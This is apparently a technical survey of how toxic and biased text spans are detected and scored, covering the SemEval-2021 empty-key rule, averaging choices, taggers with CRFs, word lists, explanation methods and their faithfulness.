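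The rule rewards a system for leaving a post unmarked, which ordinary F1 never does. A program that never marks anything scores 1 on every post with an empty key and 0 on every other post, so its average equals the share of empty keys. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) report in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* that 394 of the 2,000 SemEval test posts (19.7%) have empty keys. Marking nothing would therefore have scored 19.7%, ahead of the organisers' random baseline at 12.22%. The random baseline marks each character with a probability of one half, so it practically never leaves a post unmarked and scores 0 on all 394.

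A system that marks something in every post can't score above 80.3. Training encourages this, since only 6.1% of the keys in the training data are empty. The test post about a "despicable piece of trash" has an empty key, so a system that marks "trash" gets 0 and one that marks nothing gets 1, although most readers would prefer the first answer.

The headline score mixes two abilities:

score = e × A + (1 − e) × B

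Here e is the share of posts with empty keys, A is the share of those posts that the system leaves blank, and B is its average F1 on the remaining posts. The winning system scored 70.83 on a test set where 394 posts had empty keys (e = 0.197). It would get this score with an average F1 of 0.88 on the other posts if it left none of the 394 blank, or 0.76 if it left half of them blank.

### Two test sets called Toxic Spans

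Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, tested language models on the 1,000-post test split of Toxic Spans from the Hugging Face Hub, a site for sharing datasets and models. Because 48.6% of the answer keys in that split are empty, a program that marks nothing would score 48.6 under the SemEval rule, compared with 19.7 on the original test set.

The 1,000 posts come from the 2022 release, which Štulc and Drchal cite as their source. Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that about 5,000 of that release's 11,035 posts have empty keys. The 1,000 posts can't be half of the original 2,000 with the same keys, because 486 of them have empty keys and the whole original test set has only 394. The number of spans per post is also evidence that they come from the 2022 release.

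| Posts | Number | Empty keys | Spans per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval trial | 690 | 6.2% | 1.43 |
| SemEval training | 7,939 | 6.1% | 1.39 |
| SemEval test | 2,000 | 19.7% | 0.92 |
| 2022 release | 11,035 | about 45% | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face test split | 1,000 | 48.6% | 0.6 |

Štulc and Drchal do not name the copy they used. One candidate on the Hub is *toxic-spans* by the user heegyu. Its training file is about ten times the size of its test file, which would fit a split of roughly 10,000 training posts and 1,000 test posts.

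About 9,700 SemEval posts have marked spans, but only about 6,000 posts in the 2022 release do, so the two datasets either overlap only in part or have different answer keys. The release used three raters per post, while SemEval used up to seven. Split votes can leave a key empty, but many raters of the 2022 posts seem to have found nothing toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had five people check 87 of the posts, and a majority judged only 51 of them toxic.

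The higher share of empty keys changes how to interpret the published results. On the 2022 release, under the same rule, the best tagger scored 63.0, a program that marks every word seen inside a toxic span in the training data scored 41.0, and random marking scored 7.3. Marking nothing, a baseline Pavlopoulos and colleagues did not include, would have scored about 45, more than the word lookup. The tagger's 63.0 also can't be compared with the SemEval winner's 70.83.

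### Other ways to treat empty keys

Štulc and Drchal avoid the rule by pooling the characters of all posts before computing F1. A blank answer to an empty key then adds nothing to the score, and a wrong mark in such a post lowers precision. A system that never marks anything gets 0. Their open-weight language models scored between 13 and 33 on the toxic posts with this measure. These scores are far below the 2022 tagger's 63.0, but a large part of the 63.0 may be credit for blank answers, which the pooled scores exclude.

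Another option is to score the empty cases separately, as Kasner and colleagues do with the formula 1 / (1 + number of spans). A harmless text with one wrong span scores 0.5 and one with three scores 0.25, while the SemEval rule gives both 0. This score suits tasks such as finding translation errors, where a correct text should have no marks. It is easy to misread alone because it also covers texts where the system missed everything. On the SemEval test posts, a program that marks nothing would score 1 on the 394 posts with empty keys and usually 0.5 on the rest, averaging about 0.58. Kasner and colleagues also report F1, which would make such a program easy to spot.

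Schouten and colleagues keep the SemEval rule but average the scores for toxic and harmless texts separately, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages, so that the measure works on datasets with different shares of harmless posts. On HateXplain, where 40.6% of the posts are harmless, a program that marks nothing would score 42.5 with a plain average over all posts, but only about 6 with the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is also low for a program that marks too much. A BERT tagger trained on HateXplain scored 74.9 on the dataset's toxic posts but 12.3 on the harmless ones, where it marked something in almost nine out of ten posts, and its combined score was 21.1. When a separate classifier first filtered out the posts it judged harmless, the toxic score fell to 59.5 but the combined score rose to 68.7.

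For most purposes, it would be enough to print A and B from the formula above in separate columns, along with the share of empty keys. Readers could then compute whichever combination they prefer.

### Averaging over posts or pooling them

Suppose a test set has two posts. In the first, the answer key is the five-character word "idiot", and the system marks exactly that. In the second, the key is a 45-character insulting clause, and the system marks 15 of those characters and nothing else.

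The first post has an F1 of 1. The second has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. The average over posts is 0.75. Pooling the characters gives 20 correct characters out of 20 marked, with 50 in the key:

pooled F1 = 2 × 20 / (20 + 50) = 0.57

If the system had instead missed "idiot" and marked the whole clause correctly, the average F1 over posts would be 0.50 and the pooled F1 would be 0.95. Averaging gives every post equal weight, which suits a moderator who handles one post at a time, while pooling weights every character equally, so a few long spans can decide the result.

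An empty answer key can widen the difference between the two scores. If the original pair gains a third post with no toxic span and the system leaves it blank, the average under the SemEval rule is 0.83 and the pooled F1 stays at 0.57. If the system marks one harmless five-letter word in that post, the average falls to 0.50, but the pooled F1 falls only to 0.53.

Papers sometimes use different names for the same average. Pavlopoulos and colleagues call the SemEval average over posts a macro average, while Schouten and colleagues call it micro to distinguish it from their own average over toxic and harmless texts. A formula or a description of what is averaged is therefore more reliable than either name.

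When scores are averaged over posts, F1 can't be recomputed from the average precision and recall. In the two-post example, average precision is 1 and average recall is 0.67, which would give an F1 of 0.80 instead of 0.75. The gap can be much larger in practice. The winning team, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2021), reported a precision of 75.01, a recall of 89.66 and an F1 of 70.83 in *HITSZ-HLT at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, but the harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 81.7. They warn that the usual formula does not apply.

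Precision is 0/0 for a post in which the system marks nothing, so averaging it over posts requires a convention. Two teams seem to have chosen different ones. Both ran the same outside list of abusive words on the SemEval test posts. Zhu and colleagues report a precision of 75.1, a recall of 44.5 and an F1 of 33.1, while Schouten and colleagues report 44.7, 42.1 and 36.1. Recall and F1 roughly agree, but precision differs by 30 points. Neither paper states its convention, but Zhu and colleagues most likely counted precision as 1 for posts where the list matched nothing. This may also have raised the precision of their own word list, which the SemEval organisers describe as more precise than the winning system (76.7 against 75.0).

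### The neutral class in a macro average

Scores can also be averaged over classes. Powers and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.80 on GUS for GUS-Net, their fine-tuned BERT tagger. This is the mean of the F1 scores for generalizations (0.74), unfairness (0.61), stereotypes (0.90) and neutral (0.95), the class of tokens with no bias label. Without the neutral class, the mean is 0.75.

The paper's definition of the macro average mentions only entity types, which a reader would take to mean the three kinds of bias. But only the four-class mean matches the published figures, and the same is true for the tagger's precision and recall. The table shows recalculated averages for all four trained taggers in the paper.

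| Tagger | Generalizations | Unfairness | Stereotypes | Neutral | Reported macro-F1 | Mean of the three bias labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUS-Net (BERT) | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Nbias | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| DistilBERT | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The order of the taggers stays the same, and GUS-Net's lead over Nbias grows from 0.12 to 0.16. The neutral class helps the weaker taggers most, because all four do well on it. In a dataset where nine out of ten tokens are neutral, a tagger that marks nothing has a neutral F1 of 0.95 and a four-class macro-F1 of 0.24. Pooling raises this tagger's score further. If every token has exactly one label and neutral counts as a class, pooled F1 is the same as accuracy, so the tagger scores 0.90.

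Even 0.75 may be slightly too high. The harmonic mean of GUS-Net's precision and recall for unfairness (0.69 and 0.49) is 0.57, but the paper's table lists 0.61. Powers and colleagues may have averaged separate scores for B and I tags, which would explain the difference. With 0.57, the mean of the three bias labels is 0.74.

An F1 for the neutral class is still useful for judging how much harmless text a tagger leaves alone, but it belongs in a separate column, outside the average.

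### What the SemEval scores say about the task

The table has the main reference points from the competition, along with the score for marking nothing.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 12.22 |
| Marking nothing | 19.7 |
| List of 119 words from the training data | 64.98 |
| Median team | 67.58 |
| Winner | 70.83 |

The winner combined three neural taggers by voting and beat a list of 119 words by less than six points. A program that matches words and ignores context can therefore get most of the score. This fits the data, since most spans are single words and the most common insults in the training posts are also common in the test posts. The list also depends on how this dataset's raters marked spans. The two outside lists that Zhu and colleagues tried were much longer, at 551 and 2,989 words, but scored only 33.07 and 50.98.

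The top scores are close together partly because the answer key limits how high a system can score. Empty keys could account for up to 19.7 of the 29 points that the winner lost. Mistakes in the key and disagreement among raters lower scores further, and a better model can't recover those points except by imitating the raters' habits. The organisers still considered long and uncommon spans far from solved, but these spans are so rare that a system can fail on them and finish near the top.

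Small differences between teams mean little. Each post is worth 0.05 points, so the second-placed team's deficit of 0.06 is about the effect of one post's score changing from 0 to 1. The winner's lead over the median team equals 65 such changes, a sixth of the number of posts with empty keys. A team could gain or lose that much by leaving more or fewer posts blank, without finding insults any better.

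Repeated submissions may also have raised the top scores a little. Teams could submit up to ten times a day in the first week, five in the second and once in the last, and the best score rose until the final day. The organisers tightened the limit to discourage teams from tuning their systems to the test set.

The last-placed team scored 7.33, lower than random marking, because it submitted its predictions in the wrong order. In the right order, they would have scored about 54. Comparing a result with the score for marking nothing is a quick way to catch mistakes like this.

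### How precise is a score?

A confidence interval gives the range of scores that a different sample of texts might plausibly have produced. Powers and colleagues describe the bootstrap, a common way to compute one. A program draws sentences at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set, and then computes the score. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting scores is the interval. The program should draw whole texts rather than tokens, because tokens in the same text are not independent.

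Even without the SemEval winner's predictions, its average score of 0.708 gives a rough limit on the sampling error. Post scores lie between 0 and 1, so with that average their standard deviation is at most 0.455. Over 2,000 posts, the 95% confidence interval is therefore at most about two points either way. Comparing two systems on the same posts can usually detect smaller differences, but it requires both systems' scores for each post.

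Random variation in training or generation adds uncertainty that the bootstrap does not measure. Pavlopoulos and colleagues repeated their 2022 experiments on five random splits and found standard errors below one point. Štulc and Drchal ran every model three times and advise against reading much into differences of a point or two.

### A checklist for reading a reported F1

The table applies seven questions to two scores, the SemEval winner's 70.83 and GUS-Net's 0.80. When a paper leaves a question unanswered, readers can often find the answer in the dataset. For example, anyone with the answer keys can compute what share of them are empty and what a program that marks nothing would score.

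| Question | SemEval winner, 70.83 | GUS-Net, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Which unit does the score count? | Characters | Tokens |
| What does it average over? | 2,000 posts with equal weight | Four classes with equal weight |
| How does it treat empty keys? | 1 for a blank answer, otherwise 0; 19.7% of keys are empty | No special rule, since it scores tokens and not whole texts |
| Which classes does it include? | Toxic only | Three bias labels and neutral |
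| Which outputs did the researchers discard? | None reported | None for GUS-Net, but 42% to 86% for the fine-tuned language models they compare it with |
| What do simple baselines score? | Marking nothing 19.7, word list 64.98 | No word list or blank baseline; other trained taggers score 0.64 to 0.68 |
| How wide is the confidence interval? | Not reported; at most about two points either way | Bootstrap described, but the comparison of models has single figures |

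## Training a tagger, matching a word list, or explaining a sentence classifier

Three methods can find toxic or biased spans without asking a model to generate text. Researchers can train a tagger on texts with marked spans, look up each word in a list, or train a classifier on whole-text labels and then work out which words led to its decisions. The main practical difference is the annotation each method needs. Taggers need thousands of texts with marked spans, while classifiers need only a label for each text. Whole-text labels are far more plentiful. Civil Comments has them for more than two million comments, but only about 10,600 of those comments have SemEval spans.

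### How a tagger works

An encoder model such as BERT produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token from the whole text. The vector depends on the surrounding tokens, so "idiot" has one vector in "That idiot is a piece of garbage" and another in "I felt like an idiot". A small classifier multiplies each vector by learned weights to get a score for each of the tags B, I and O, and the simplest taggers pick the tag with the highest score. During training, the loss is higher when the tagger gives the correct tag a lower probability, and the training program adjusts the classifier and the encoder together to reduce the loss.

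The classifier on top can be very simple. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes a tagger for personal information that uses a single layer of weights. The best of seven more elaborate designs gained 1.6 F1 points on validation data but lost 0.3 when the developers repeated the run, so they kept the single layer. Zhu and colleagues, who won the SemEval competition, found that encoder size made no significant difference either, and used the small version of BERT.

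How much annotation a tagger needs depends on the data, but *MUTEX* gives a rough guide. It uses XLM-R, an encoder trained on about 100 languages, to tag toxic words in 14,342 Urdu texts from social media, news sites and YouTube. Token F1 was 53.5 with 2,868 texts and 60.0 with all of them, and the last fifth of the data added only 0.7 points. In a sample of 500 test predictions, 34% of the errors were boundary mistakes, such as marking "stupid" when the annotated span was "extremely stupid person". Another 40% involved sarcasm, context or indirect insults, and more examples of ordinary insults would probably not fix those.

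### Ruling out impossible tag sequences

A tagger that chooses each tag separately can produce an I with no B before it. A conditional random field (CRF) prevents this by scoring whole sequences of tags. The score of a sequence is the sum of the tagger's scores for the individual tags and a learned score for each transition from one tag to the next:

score(y) = sum of tag scores + sum of transition scores

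Suppose a tagger gives these scores to the end of the example sentence:

| Word | B | I | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| piece | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| of | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| garbage | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Taking the highest-scoring tag for each word gives B O I, which is not a valid sequence. Suppose the CRF has learned a transition score of −10 for O to I, 0.5 for both B to I and I to I, and 0 for the rest. B O I then scores 5.5 − 10 = −4.5, while B I I scores 5.0 + 1.0 = 6.0, the highest of any sequence, so the CRF marks all of "piece of garbage". Without the CRF, either way of repairing the stray I would have lost at least one word.

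Training adjusts the CRF's weights to raise the probability of the correct tag sequence, which is exp(score) for that sequence divided by the sum of exp(score) over all possible sequences. A 35-word comment has 3^35 possible sequences, but a standard algorithm finds the highest-scoring one without listing them all.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that many SemEval teams put a CRF on top of their encoders, a design borrowed from systems that find names in text. In *MUTEX*, adding a CRF eliminated invalid tag sequences, which had been 8.3% of the total, but raised F1 only from 58.7 to 60.0. The paper elsewhere gives this 1.3-point gain as 1.0 points. It also reports a p-value of 0.023 over five runs, which is the one-sided figure for its test statistic; the two-sided figure is about 0.045. *AEGIS* also uses a CRF to keep its tags valid.

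### Predicting where spans start and end

Instead of tagging every token, a model can predict the positions where spans start and end. Zhu and colleagues call this span boundary detection. For each token with vector x, their model computes two probabilities:

p(start) = σ(w₁ · x + b₁)

p(end) = σ(w₂ · [x; p(start)] + b₂)

σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, the w's and b's are learned weights, and [x; p(start)] is the vector with the start probability appended. Tokens with a start or end probability above 0.5 become starts or ends, and the program pairs each start with the nearest end to its right. Older systems for answering questions about a passage chose one start and one end for the whole text, so they could return only one span.

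For the example sentence, a perfect model predicts starts at "idiot" and "piece" and ends at "idiot" and "garbage". If the model misses the end at "idiot", the program pairs the start at "idiot" with the end at "garbage" and marks "idiot is a piece of garbage" as a single span. A tagger that mislabeled one word would usually still label the rest of the sentence correctly.

On posts with at most one span, start-end prediction scored 69.11 and tagging 68.49. On posts with several spans, tagging led by 77.1 to 73.74, because start-end prediction can pair a start with the wrong end. A single span allows only one pairing, and the model has fewer possible answers to choose from than a tagger does. The first group also includes the posts with empty keys, so some of start-end prediction's advantage there may come from leaving more of them blank.

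The two effects roughly cancel. The test set has about 1,840 spans, and 1,606 of its 2,000 posts have at least one, so at most about 240 posts can have more than one. A 3.4-point lead on those posts adds about 0.4 points to the overall score, and a 0.6-point lead on the rest adds about the same.

A third design scores whole candidate phrases. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) compares this design with BIO tagging for finding arguments in contributions to public consultations. The BIO tagger did better on validation data.

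### How the 2021 winner combined them

Zhu and colleagues trained three models on 6,894 posts. Two were taggers with a CRF, and one of them also had an LSTM layer, which reads the sequence of vectors in order. The third predicted where each span starts and ends. The team then marked a character if at least two of the three models had marked it.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
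| BERT + CRF | 74.50 | 88.10 | 69.44 |
| BERT + LSTM + CRF | 71.99 | 89.96 | 69.34 |
| BERT, starts and ends | 76.29 | 86.77 | 69.34 |
| Vote of all three | 75.01 | 89.66 | 70.83 |

Majority voting helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose the correct spans are "idiot" and "piece of garbage". One tagger returns exactly these, the other returns "idiot" and "garbage", and the start-end model returns "idiot is a piece of garbage". "Idiot" and "garbage" get three votes each, "piece of" gets two, and "is a" gets one, so the majority vote returns the correct spans.

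Pavlopoulos and colleagues say the winning system used an older search algorithm to combine span starts and ends, but Zhu and colleagues, who built the system, explicitly rejected that algorithm because it needs two extra settings. Pavlopoulos and colleagues also say that one component was better on long spans, but the published comparison is by number of spans, not length.

The second-placed team scored 70.77 with a different kind of ensemble. According to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, it first trained the encoder RoBERTa to classify whole posts as toxic or not, then to tag spans. It used this tagger to mark spans in 30,000 more toxic posts and trained a second model on them. The ensemble kept only the characters that both models marked. It scored slightly higher than either model alone, probably because the second model had learned from the first and made similar mistakes.

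### When most tokens are harmless

Most tokens are outside every span, so a tagger can reduce its loss by giving higher probabilities to the correct tags of harmless words. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln(p) per token, where p is the probability the tagger gives to the correct tag. If a text has 100 harmless tokens, each with p = 0.95, and one insult with p = 0.3, the harmless tokens add 100 × 0.051 = 5.1 to the loss and the insult adds 1.2. About 80% of the loss then comes from tokens the tagger already gets right.

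Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, which shrinks the contribution of easy tokens. With γ = 2, the harmless tokens in the example add 0.013 in total and the insult adds 0.59, so 98% of the loss now comes from the insult. Focal loss also has a weight, α. Powers and colleagues set it to 0.65, which multiplies the loss by 0.65 where a label applies and by 0.35 where it doesn't.

GUS-Net, which trains a tagger for social bias, tested focal loss by replacing it with cross-entropy. The overall cross-entropy results match those of its Nbias baseline, so the two are apparently the same run, and the baseline's per-class results show which classes lost recall.

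| Measure on GUS | Cross-entropy | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, macro average | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Recall, macro average | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| F1, macro average | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Precision, unfairness | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Recall, unfairness | 0.11 | 0.49 |

With cross-entropy, the tagger marked few words and was usually right about them. It found more than four times as many unfair words with focal loss, but its precision was lower. The averages include the neutral class. The drop in precision may be smaller than it looks, because the four per-class precisions printed for the baseline average 0.87, not 0.93.

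Focal loss may not deserve all the credit. The paper describes the same loss for its DistilBERT and RoBERTa taggers, but their recall on unfairness was only 0.08 and 0.03. The discount for easy tokens (γ) also seems to matter less than the weight on rare labels (α). When Powers and colleagues varied γ from 0.5 to 4, macro-F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.80, whereas increasing α from 0.1 to 0.65 raised it from 0.42 to 0.80. They describe these as validation results, but at the chosen settings the scores for every class are identical to the test scores, so they may have tuned the settings on the test data.

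Plain weighting scored slightly higher than focal loss on the Urdu data, 60.0 compared with 59.4. In that data, 72% of tokens are O, 15% are B and 13% are I, so *MUTEX* multiplies their losses by 0.46, 2.21 and 2.56 respectively.

Changing the threshold requires no retraining. GUS-Net applies a label to a token if the label's probability passes a threshold, 0.5 by default. If the tagger gives "lazy" a 0.35 probability of being unfair, it marks the word at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Powers and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of the six B and I labels, picking the values with the best macro-F1 on validation data. They kept 0.5 in some comparisons but did not say which. If the cross-entropy run was one of these, part of its low recall may come from the threshold rather than the loss.

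Adding a constant to every O score in a CRF has a similar effect to changing a probability threshold, which a CRF lacks because no single probability decides a tag. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* uses this method to trade recall for precision. A moderation team could use the same setting to choose between missing fewer insults and highlighting less harmless text.

### Matching a word list

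A word list needs no neural network at all. Zhu and colleagues built theirs by giving every word in the training data a score:

toxic score = times the word appears inside a marked span / times it appears anywhere

A word's score is the fraction of its appearances that raters marked. If "idiot" appears 400 times and raters marked it 360 times, its score is 0.9. The word list contains the 119 words that scored above 0.5. To find spans in a new post, the program marks every word on the list.

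The list had a precision of 76.71, a recall of 82.22 and an F1 of 64.98. Precision is high because the list includes only words that raters marked in more than half of their appearances. Without this filter, another team's list of every token that raters had ever marked as toxic scored only 41.61, according to Pavlopoulos and colleagues, because long spans contain many ordinary words. A list derived from whole-post labels instead of spans scored about the same, 41.55.

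Zhu and colleagues also plotted the scores for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. They write that precision falls and recall rises as the list gets shorter, which is almost certainly backwards. The plot peaks at 64.98, the same as the list's test score, so they seem to have plotted scores on the test posts. A threshold chosen without seeing those posts might have scored slightly lower.

A word list can't find insults that weren't in the training data, and it can miss a word that is misspelled. It also ignores context, so it always marks "idiot", even where the word is harmless, and never marks a word like "trash" in the example above, even when it is an insult. Nor can it mark all of "piece of garbage", because "of" will never be on the list. Neural taggers had a similar problem with phrases. Pavlopoulos and colleagues note that many systems tended not to mark words like "of" inside longer spans.

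Adding related words to the list slightly lowered F1. Zhu and colleagues extended the list to 231 words with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and in a separate test to 186 words with words that had similar GloVe word vectors. Recall rose to 84.05 and 83.34 respectively, but precision fell to 72.56 and 73.98. Many synonyms of an insult are harmless words, so adding them can lower precision.

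### Getting spans from a whole-post classifier

The remaining method starts with a classifier trained only to label whole posts as toxic or not. A separate technique scores each word by its effect on the classifier's decision, and words that score above a threshold become the predicted spans. Such techniques differ in how they compute the score.

Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of toxicity to versions of the example sentence:

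| Insults left in the sentence | Probability of toxicity |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| "idiot" only | 0.90 |
| "piece of garbage" only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.95 |

- **Erasure** removes one part at a time and records how far the probability falls. Removing "idiot" lowers it by 0.15 and removing "piece of garbage" by 0.05. Both look unimportant because either insult is enough on its own.
- **SHAP** averages a word's effect over different combinations of the other words. "Idiot" adds 0.85 to a sentence with no other insult and 0.15 to one that already has an insult, so its score is 0.50. "Piece of garbage" gets the average of 0.75 and 0.05, which is 0.40. The two scores add up to 0.90, the full difference between the harmless sentence and the original.
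- **LIME** makes many copies of the text with random words removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the results. The weights are the word scores.
- **Attention** uses the weights that the model itself gives to each token when it combines them. These cost almost nothing to compute, but a token with a large weight need not have changed the decision.
- **Integrated gradients** measures how sensitive the output is to each token, averaged over steps from a blank input to the real text.

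In 2021, SemEval teams tried the first four. Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected their scores:

| Classifier | Technique | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Erasure | 38.29 |
| LSTM | Attention | 49.70 and 50.07 (two teams) |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 58.88 |
| Support vector machine | LIME | 59.21 |
| BERT | SHAP | 59.87 |

The two classifiers in the LIME rows are much simpler than BERT but scored within a point of it, probably because a weighted list of words can pick out most single-word insults. Since no team tried every technique on the same classifier, the table can't show which technique is best. The organisers wrote that methods that work on any classifier beat attention, but erasure, one of those methods, has the lowest score in their own table.

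Even the best of these systems scored lower than the 119-word list, but building the list required marked spans. Pavlopoulos and colleagues considered the systems' approach promising because it needs no marked spans. The gap has narrowed in at least one newer comparison. *MUTEX* tests a model in which one part selects a few words and the other must classify the text from those words alone, with a penalty for selecting too many. The model learned only from whole-text labels and had a token F1 of 53.8, against 60.0 for the tagger.

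### Matching people's marks is not the same as explaining the model

Researchers judge word-level explanations by their plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how closely an explanation matches the words people marked, and researchers measure it with the same token F1 and overlap scores they use for other span predictions. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the classifier relied on, whether or not people would agree.

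Faithful and plausible explanations can differ. A classifier might flag "Teenagers are lazy" mostly because it has learned to associate the word "teenagers" with complaints. A faithful explanation would reveal this fault by highlighting "teenagers", while a plausible one would highlight "lazy". Only plausibility matters for masking insults, but faithfulness matters more for an auditor, or for a moderator deciding whether to trust a flag.

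The usual tests of faithfulness remove words and run the classifier again:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words alone)

High comprehensiveness means the classifier's prediction depended on the highlighted words, and low sufficiency means those words were enough by themselves to produce it. With the probabilities in the table above, and treating the rest of the sentence as neutral, highlighting only "idiot" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 and a sufficiency of 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Highlighting both insults gives 0.90 and 0.

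Comprehensiveness rises with the number of words removed, so only explanations of similar length can be compared fairly. In their tests on hate speech in three languages, Rehman and colleagues always removed five tokens. Their Telugu comments average 6.5 words, so the test may delete most of a comment. Text with many words removed is also unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and the classifier's predicted probability may change for that reason alone.

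Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, show how far an explanation's agreement with people's marks can diverge from its faithfulness to the classifier. They trained classifiers on HateXplain and on BullySent, a set of about 6,500 posts that mix Hindi and English. Each classifier had an extra loss that pushed one type of explanation towards the words people had marked. The table gives token F1 against people's marks and the fall in the classifier's confidence when the words highlighted by the explanation are removed, which tests faithfulness. "Gradient × input" is a faster method related to integrated gradients.

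| Explanation | HateXplain: token F1 | HateXplain: fall in confidence | BullySent: token F1 | BullySent: fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

On HateXplain, attention matched human annotations best, but integrated gradients found the words that mattered most to the classifier. On BullySent, integrated gradients had by far the largest effect on confidence, although its token F1 was only 0.22. The number of words removed varied, which may account for some of the differences. The extra loss improved classification slightly, raising F1 on HateXplain from 0.82 to at most 0.84.

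### Training classifiers on people's reasons

Pushing attention towards human rationales is now a common way to make explanations more plausible. The basic version is SRA, which Muscato and colleagues trained on different answer keys. It comes from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025). Its loss has two parts:

loss = cross-entropy for the label + α × mean squared error between the attention weights and the human marks

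The second part applies only to offensive or hateful posts with marked words, because a harmless post has no words to point to.

*Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (Vargas, Trager and colleagues, 2026) used the same loss with different marks. In 7,000 Brazilian comments, annotators marked the words that expressed a moral judgement, such as an accusation of cheating or betrayal. With a Portuguese version of BERT, token F1 rose from 0.846 to 0.896 and classification improved by less than one point. Of the two faithfulness measures, sufficiency improved from 0.066 to 0.043 but comprehensiveness worsened from 0.173 to 0.153.

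In their results, a multilingual version of BERT was right only 53% of the time on data that is half offensive, which is barely better than guessing. Its explanations still looked plausible, with a token F1 of 0.88 against the human marks. Comprehensiveness was 0.01, so removing the highlighted words made almost no difference to the classifier. A plausibility score is therefore of little use for judging a classifier without its accuracy and a faithfulness test.

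X-MuTeST, by Rehman and colleagues, trains in two stages. For the first three passes through the training data, a loss pushes attention towards the words that annotators marked. In the second stage, the target is instead the words that the model's own explanation method ranks highest, usually five per text. The final explanation also includes every word that the language model Llama 3.1 labels as hateful. The table shows token F1 against the human marks at different steps.

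| Language | Ordinary training, LIME | Human rationales, LIME | Human rationales, own method | Both stages, plus Llama's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.552 | 0.561 | 0.575 | 0.623 |
| Hindi | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.401 | 0.434 |
| English | 0.391 | 0.455 | 0.474 | 0.513 |

Training on human rationales helped in English but made little difference in Telugu and Hindi, where the choice of explanation method or the final step had a larger effect. The last column combines two changes, so the results don't separate the effect of the second stage from Llama's contribution. Adding Llama's words also makes the result a weaker explanation of the classifier, which may not have relied on those words.

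The paper's explanation method runs the classifier on each word, pair and triple of words, and gives a high score to those whose output differs most from the output for the full text. The formula implies that the classifier reads each fragment alone. In that case, "idiot" would give nearly the same output as the whole insulting sentence and get a low score. The method makes more sense if the program removes each fragment from the text instead, so anyone who wants to reuse it should check the code.

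### Explanations that form whole spans

Word scores often highlight scattered pieces instead of phrases. The problem is worse in Chinese, where most models read one character at a time and a single character may mean little. Li, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *ToxiTrace*, address this with a classifier that learns from whole-text labels and from spans that a language model marked:

1. They train an encoder to classify texts as toxic or harmless.
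2. They compute how sensitive its decision is to each character. An algorithm scans these values from left to right and from right to left, looking for sharp rises and falls, and joins the characters between them into spans.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large language model from Google, corrects and extends the spans.
4. Training continues with a loss that makes the classifier more sensitive to characters inside the corrected spans than to those outside. Another loss teaches it to separate toxic from harmless texts using arguments that a smaller Gemini model wrote for each side.

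Finding spans in new text requires only the encoder and the scanning algorithm. Li and colleagues tested the method on 2,533 toxic Chinese texts with marked spans. In the rows without a named technique, the encoder is RoBERTa.

| Method | Character F1 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 33.2 | 42 seconds |
| Sensitivity, top 15% of characters | 43.0 | 2 minutes |
| LIME | 47.9 | 27 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 49.9 | about 1.2 hours |
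| CRF tagger trained on language-model spans | 53.1 | 1 minute |
| Sensitivity, scanning algorithm | 55.2 | 2 minutes |
| ToxiTrace | 77.6 | 2 minutes |

Scanning for whole spans added 12 points without any further training. The researchers then removed one component at a time to find the source of the remaining gain, counting the spans that overlapped the key by more than half. F1 was 77.9 for the full system, 75.2 without the arguments, 72.0 without Gemini's corrections and 65.2 without the loss on sensitivity. The plain encoder with the same scanning algorithm scored 65.1, so almost all of the remaining gain depends on that loss. ToxiTrace needs no human span annotation, but it needs a strong language model to supply the training spans.

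Li and colleagues also checked faithfulness by masking the spans. The classifier's confidence fell further for ToxiTrace than for an encoder with ordinary training. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens, and average confidence rose slightly, from 0.887 to 0.902, so masking alone does not explain the drop.

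## Asking a large language model to mark the spans

An encoder model tags every token in the input, which gives the position of each span. A large language model (LLM) only generates text, which has no built-in link to positions in the input. To mark "idiot" in a comment, an LLM has to write something that a program can trace back to the right five characters. It can copy the comment and put tags around the insult, count characters and give the insult's position, or quote the insult. Semin and colleagues call these strategies tagging, indexing and matching.

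LLMs are attractive because they don't need thousands of annotated texts. A researcher describes the labels in a prompt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and can change the definition of toxicity by editing a sentence.

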